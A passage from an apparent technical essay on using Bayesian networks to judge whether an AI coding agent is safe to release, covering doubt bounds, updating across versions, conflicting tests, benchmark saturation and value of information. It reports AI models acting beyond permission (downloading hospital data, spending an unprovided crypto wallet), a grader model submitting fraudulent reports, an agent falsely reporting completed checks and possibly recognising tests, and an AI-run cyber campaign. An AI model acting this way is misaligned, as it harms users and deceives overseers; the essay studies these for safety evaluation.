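Both examples show bad ways of combining probabilities. A better way is to add up the doubt about each hazard, meaning the probability that it is not under control. The probability that at least one hazard is not under control can't exceed this sum, however the hazards depend on one another. With 0.1% doubt for each of 21 hazards, the total doubt is at most 2.1%. If one hazard has no evidence, the bound rises to 100%, which makes the gap obvious. Splitting a hazard doesn't change the bound as long as the builder also splits its doubt between the parts. The bound can be very cautious, though. With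 5% doubt per hazard, it exceeds 100% and is useless.

Graydon and Holloway's broader objection, which is harder to answer, is that they found little evidence that any of the methods gives trustworthy results when working engineers use it. Most proposals were supported by a single example with a plausible answer. Only two had been assessed empirically, one in an experiment with 31 master's students and the other in a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that the method would lead to more accurate assessments. The students' answers also helped to set the parameters of the method being tested, and the survey measured opinions about accuracy rather than accuracy itself. Graydon and Holloway want controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone recommends using such methods to help justify putting a critical system into service.

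The defect studies provide roughly the kind of historical evidence they ask for, and the BARD experiments compared people's reasoning with and without a network. But the defect network was revised after its first trial, and the BARD problems had known answers. Neither set of studies shows that a network improves decisions about releasing AI models. Until a study does, it seems right to use a network to find weak assumptions and choose tests, but not to release an agent just because its calculated probability is below a cut-off.

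### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright asked how much a second argument adds to a claim that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The first argument is that the system passed its tests, and the second is that it passed formal verification. In a reasonably plausible example, adding the second argument cut the remaining doubt to a third of what it had been. But they also found cases in which a completely successful second argument lowered confidence in the claim.

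For example, suppose the coding agent's two tests rely on the same written definition of a completed check, and there is a 10% chance that the definition is wrong. If it is wrong, every agent passes both tests. If it is right, the first test has its usual error rates, and the second is so strict that it passes only 10% of agents without the tendency and 1% of those with it. The table shows 10,000 hypothetical cases.

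| | Definition right, no tendency | Definition right, tendency | Definition wrong, no tendency | Definition wrong, tendency | Probability of the tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 7,200 | 1,800 | 800 | 200 | 0.20 |
| Clean on the first test | 6,480 | 540 | 800 | 200 | 0.092 |
| Clean on both | 648 | 5 | 800 | 200 | 0.124 |

A clean result on the second test alone would be reassuring, lowering the probability from 0.20 to about 0.125, but after a clean first test it raises the probability from 0.092 to 0.124. Hardly any agent passes such a strict test when the definition is right, so the second pass raises the chance that the definition is wrong from 12% to 60%. If the definition is wrong, the first test was uninformative too.

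The calculation is correct given the assumptions, although it looks like a defect in the method. An examiner who saw a perfect score on a nearly impossible paper might also suspect the marking. A developer therefore can't assume that more good results always make an agent safer to release. The developer can also use the network to choose what to check next. If an independent engineer confirms that the definition is right, the probability after two clean results falls to 0.008.

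Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether such reversals would occur when real experts judge real systems. They found the reversals by working with formulas instead of a single set of numbers, which showed how the result depends on each assumption. A developer with a small network can look for reversals by checking whether each favourable result lowers the estimated risk across the whole plausible range of inputs. If a favourable result sometimes raises the estimate, the experts should decide whether they believe the assumptions that cause this.

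### False precision

Even a correctly built network may give an answer that looks more exact than it is. Graydon and Holloway warn that the appearance of rigour could lead decision-makers to trust what earlier critics called "superficially plausible nonsense".

Jackson and colleagues reply that a network can use a distribution for each uncertain quantity, and that these distributions should represent the ranges experts find plausible, not measured frequencies. A range is better than a single number, but it can also be falsely precise. In the sensitivity analysis, the result ranged from 0.006 to 0.27 when the prior and the sensitivity varied together, and that range still assumed that the agent couldn't recognise a test. A report of such a range should state which uncertainties it leaves out.

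*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests also using the calculations to rank doubts about a safety case. The ranking depends on how much each doubt would reduce confidence in the main claim, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be justified and how much work it would take to resolve. For the coding agent, full recognition of the tests would raise the probability of the tendency from 0.077 to 0.20, a sensitivity of 0.50 would raise it to 0.12, and a specificity of 0.80 would raise it only to 0.086. The order would be the same even if each figure were somewhat wrong.

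The same paper recommends presenting confidence visually to executives where possible, since they may have little technical background. A chart with one bar for each uncertain input and a line at the 0.05 cut-off would show at a glance that the plausible answers lie on both sides of it.

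## Updating the model and choosing the next evaluation

The developer will need to change the coding agent's network after the first release decision, and how depends on what they have learned. After another test of the same agent, they only need to update the probabilities using Bayes' rule. If they retrain the agent, the earlier results apply only partly to the new version. If the graph can hardly explain a new result, they have to redraw it, because updating the probabilities can't add a missing variable.

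### When the AI model changes

Suppose version 1 of the agent made 4 false reports in 200 test jobs. The developer retrains it, and version 2 makes 3 false reports in 20 jobs. The prior again counts as 10 imagined runs, one of them a failure. A simple way to discount the old results is to count each old job as a fraction *w* of a new one:

estimated rate = (1 + 4*w* + 3) / (10 + 200*w* + 20).

Statisticians call this a power prior. The estimate is 3.5% with *w* = 1 and 13.3% with *w* = 0. A developer who accepts a rate of up to 5% would release version 2 if *w* is above 0.42. In their paper on risk thresholds, Jackson and colleagues also count an expert's estimate as a number of imagined observations, so one calculation can combine expert opinion, old results and new results.

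The best guide to *w* is how much earlier versions have differed. If the rate typically shifts by about 2 percentage points from one version to the next, a known old rate of 2% is worth only

0.02 × 0.98 / 0.02² − 1 = 48 jobs

of evidence about the new version, even if the developer tested the old one on a million jobs. With only 200 old jobs, the old rate is itself uncertain, and the figure drops to about 38. That makes *w* about 0.19 and the estimate 7.0%.

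The new results are also evidence about how far the old ones apply. An agent that makes false reports on 2% of jobs would make three or more in 20 jobs less than 1% of the time. Suppose the developer had assumed an 80% chance that retraining left the habit unchanged, and would use the original prior if it had changed. The three false reports lower that chance to 34%, and the estimated rate is then about 10%. This takes more work than choosing a fixed *w*, but old results lose influence when new ones contradict them.

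For the yes/no tendency, the developer can use a network with time steps, also called a dynamic Bayesian network. It contains a copy of the graph for each version, with an arrow from Tendency in one copy to Tendency in the next. Suppose retraining leaves an existing tendency in place 80% of the time and introduces it into 5% of the agents that lacked it. If *p* is the probability for the old version, then

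probability for the new version = 0.80 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*).

After two independent clean tests, *p* is 0.027. Without further tests, it rises to 0.070, 0.103 and 0.127 over the next three versions and gradually returns to the original 0.20. One clean test of each new version would keep it at about 0.025, provided the tests' errors are independent. If the habit stays hidden on short jobs in every version, the network also needs an arrow linking this flaw from each version to the next. Otherwise, it will treat each release's clean test as new evidence that the habit is absent, even though the tests share the same blind spot.

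### When results conflict

Suppose four tests on short jobs find nothing, but three tests on long jobs all flag the agent. If the seven tests have the usual error rates and err independently, the network gives a probability of 0.51 that the agent has the tendency. These results would be very unusual whether or not the agent had the tendency, but the 0.51 looks like ordinary uncertainty.

One way to detect the problem is to compare the probability of the combined results with the probabilities of the two groups of results taken separately:

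P(four clean) × P(three flags) / P(four clean and three flags) = 0.527 × 0.069 / 0.00108 ≈ 34.

Results that agree about a common cause give a ratio below 1. A ratio far above 1 suggests either chance or a variable that affects the two groups of tests differently. Here, job length is the obvious candidate.

The developer therefore draws a second graph, in which half of the agents with the tendency show it only on long jobs. Short tests flag those agents no more often than honest ones. Instead of simply switching graphs, the developer can use Bayesian model averaging, which gives each graph a weight and updates it in proportion to

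old weight × probability of the results under that graph.

| | Original graph | Graph with job length |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the results | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the results | 0.0011 | 0.0233 |
| Weight after the results | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Probability of the tendency | 0.51 | 0.98 |

The probability of the tendency, averaged across the graphs using the new weights, is 0.84. The second graph started with little weight but now has most of it, because the results are about 22 times more probable under that graph.

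However, the developer drew the second graph after seeing the results and could have tailored it to them. It is now hard to say what weight that graph would have had beforehand, so new tests on short and long jobs would compare the graphs more fairly. The method also divides all the weight among the graphs already drawn, even if all of them are wrong.

Jackson and colleagues note in their workshop paper that Bayesian model averaging has worked well in weather forecasting, producing well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the raw set of forecasts. But weather forecasters can soon check their forecasts against the actual weather. For AI risk, test results can shift weight between graphs that make different predictions about tests. Graphs that differ only about incidents will keep their original weights until incident data are available, which is a good reason to keep reporting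 their predictions separately.

A conflict of this kind arose in November 2026 over how well AI models do research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's own agents completed only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

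Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from data of this sort that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. A missing variable seems a better explanation, since each measurement could be accurate for a different kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. METR's update also included tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A network with one variable for research ability would average these findings, so it would do better with separate variables for work that a program can check and work that needs judgement.

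### A register of assumptions

The written record that experts keep while drawing the arrows can grow into a register of everything the answer depends on. The participants in the 22-expert workshop, which Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2026, proposed tracking the assumptions behind each number, with the evidence for them and the confidence they deserve. For the coding agent, some entries might be:

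| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | What triggers a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test flags 70% of agents with the tendency | Ten agents trained to have it | Low | Customers catch an agent that the test passed |
| Both tests err independently | They use different jobs | Low | Both miss the same agent |
| Customers leave the log check on | Contract terms | Medium | Usage data show that many have turned it off |
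| The agent can't alter the log | An engineer's review | High | A new version gets wider access to files |

Workshop participants didn't agree on how often to update a model, but they generally thought that substantive changes in the evidence should trigger updates, not just fixed dates. Their examples include the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, new evaluation results and the failure of a core assumption. A fixed schedule can be too slow when things change quickly and can waste effort on updates when little has changed.

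A novel incident may require a new graph as well as new probabilities. In the extortion campaign of early 2025, a criminal still directed the AI agent. Jackson and colleagues recount that by November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A network built after the first campaign might include a human operator's skill at every stage. Raising each stage's probability of success would not properly represent the second campaign, because the operator's skill no longer mattered at most stages.

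Triggers also depend on somebody noticing the event. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI learned of three incidents from June only in August or September. A developer that revised its network only after known incidents would have used an outdated one until then. Scheduled reviews, perhaps every three months, seem a sensible fallback and a chance to look for missed triggers.

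### Benchmarks that stop moving the estimate

A benchmark is saturated when nearly every current model does well on it. Suppose the pass rate is 99% among models that could help a skilled attacker and 95% among models that couldn't. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model has the dangerous capability by only 1.04. The network's estimate stops changing, which a reader could mistake for the risk levelling off. SaferAI's cyber models have a ceiling of this kind. Their highest setting is an AI model that solves every selected task, so any more capable model gets the same estimate.

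Saturation also makes it hard to say how capable a model might be. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's range for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. When the model fails few tasks, the data can establish a minimum much better than a maximum.

The usual remedy is to add harder tasks. In January, METR (2026) increased its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured how long people take on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

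METR added longer tasks in November, but Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the best model's horizon would grow eightfold in about 11 months, so a benchmark whose longest tasks are now eight times that horizon would then have none beyond it. An evaluator should therefore start on the replacement while the current benchmark still works, and run both on several of the same models so that expert estimates tied to the old scores can be applied to the new ones.

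Human completion times are also less certain for harder tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for this. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. A network can therefore treat the doubling time as more certain than the horizon, which should have a wide range.

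Tests that every model fails are also useless for comparing current models, but they are worth keeping in case a later model passes. For example, if METR's staff ever judge an AI-designed evaluation useful, that one result will be more informative than another hundred passes on a saturated benchmark.

### Incidents as data

Once the agent is on sale, its record with customers becomes evidence about whether it has the tendency. Suppose experts put the probability of an incident within 90 days at 0.25 if the agent has the tendency and 0.01 if it doesn't. For an agent released after one clean test, an incident raises the probability of the tendency from 0.077 to 0.68, while 90 days without one lowers it only to 0.059. If customers report just one incident in five, 90 days without a report lowers it to 0.074.

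These calculations need a known number of users over a known period, and public lists of incidents seldom include either. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI models misbehaving. In one that Forlini describes, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it. The rate would be about one in 53,000 if the 19 cases came from a million tasks, and about one in 53 million if they came from a billion. Some of the cases happened during testing, so even the number of customers' tasks would be the wrong denominator.

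The count depends on reporting as well as behaviour:

published cases = tasks × rate of misbehaviour × share noticed × share published.

OpenAI has changed both of the last two factors. After the incidents, it extended its monitoring to all its evaluation traffic and reinforcement learning, the part of training in which models practise tasks by trial and error. If this raised the share of cases noticed from 20% to 80%, the number of published cases would quadruple even if the models behaved as before. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a regular process for disclosure, which had previously been ad hoc, according to *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026).

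Under OpenAI's new process for reporting unexpected model behaviour, any employee can flag a case, and investigators decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports a target of six business days for cases that are ready for disclosure and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, so the most serious incidents may appear last. OpenAI warns against using the reports to judge how often such behaviour occurs.

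The dates of the 19 cases are also unreliable evidence of a trend, because OpenAI discovered or disclosed most of the cases months after they happened. Most happened in May or June, which could mean that the models of those months behaved worse, but a short list for September may only mean that the company has not yet found September's cases. Judging companies by the number of cases they publish would also favor a company that publishes none.

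A single case can still show that a graph has left something out. In the most recent of the 19 cases, on October 6, an AI model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. In the coding agent's network, the grader makes only random mistakes, so the network can't represent a grader that falsifies its own results. The developer can add that possibility without knowing how common it is. Estimating its frequency would take a random sample of work, like the one Yang and colleagues examined.

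### Which evaluation to run next

A test is worth running if its result could change a decision and the expected benefit exceeds the expense of running it. That benefit, the value of information, is the expected loss from deciding now minus the expected loss from deciding after seeing the result. Suppose releasing an agent with the tendency causes a loss of 100, releasing one without it causes no loss, and withholding either causes a loss of 10. Releasing then has the lower expected loss when the probability of the tendency is below 0.10. After one clean test the probability is 0.077, so the developer would release the agent, with an expected loss of 7.7.

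A second, independent test with the same error rates has an 85% chance of coming out clean. The probability of the tendency would then be 0.027, and the developer would release the agent with an expected loss of 2.7. If the test flags the agent, the probability rises to 0.37, and the developer would withhold it at a cost of 10. The expected loss with the test is

0.854 × 2.7 + 0.146 × 10 ≈ 3.8,

so the test is worth about 3.9. A test that repeats all of the first one's flaws can't change the decision and is worth nothing. The table compares these with other possible tests.

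| Second test | Chance of a flag | Expected loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats all of the first test's flaws | 0% | 7.7 | 0 |
| Halfway between repeating and independent | 7% | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Independent but less accurate (sensitivity 0.60, specificity 0.85) | 18% | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Independent, same accuracy | 15% | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Perfect | 8% | 0.8 | 6.9 |

The less accurate independent test is worth more than a test that is as accurate as the first but shares half of its errors. No test is worth running if it costs more than 6.9, including the cost of delay.

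The value of a test depends on the costs assumed. The cut-off of 0.05 used so far would follow from a cost of 200 for releasing an agent with the tendency. A developer facing that cost would withhold the agent after one clean test. A second, independent clean result would change the decision, and by coincidence the independent test is again worth 3.9. The halfway test would be worth nothing, because a clean result would leave the probability at 0.054, still above the cut-off. A developer who ignored its customers' losses and put the cost at 30 would value the independent test at only 0.15. An outside regulator may therefore want tests that a developer has little reason to pay for.

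The same method can show which of the network's own numbers to investigate. The expected value of partial perfect information is how much the expected loss would fall if somebody learned one number exactly before deciding. Marx used it to rank the variables in the AI-drafted biorisk graph by how much new evaluations of each could change the choice of safeguard. Suppose the sensitivity of the coding agent's test is equally likely to be 0.50 or 0.90. After a clean result, the developer should withhold the agent in the first case and release it in the second, so finding out which is true would lower the expected loss by about 1.2. If the specificity could be either 0.80 or 0.99, the developer should release the agent in both cases, so finding out which is true would not lower the expected loss.

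Murray and colleagues suggest using risk models to find the largest sources of uncertainty and the places where more evaluation would have the greatest impact. These may differ, since a very uncertain number can have no effect on the decision. Marx also calculates how much expected harm would change if a variable were switched off completely. This is a better guide to where a safeguard would help than to what to measure.

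Sometimes it is better to check the graph before buying a test. Suppose the second test costs 2 and is equally likely to be fully independent of the first or to share all of its flaws. Its expected value is then just under 2, so the developer should not buy it. But if the developer could first find out which is true, it would buy only an independent test, for an expected gain of about 1. Running both tests on other agents would therefore be worthwhile if it settled the question for less than that.
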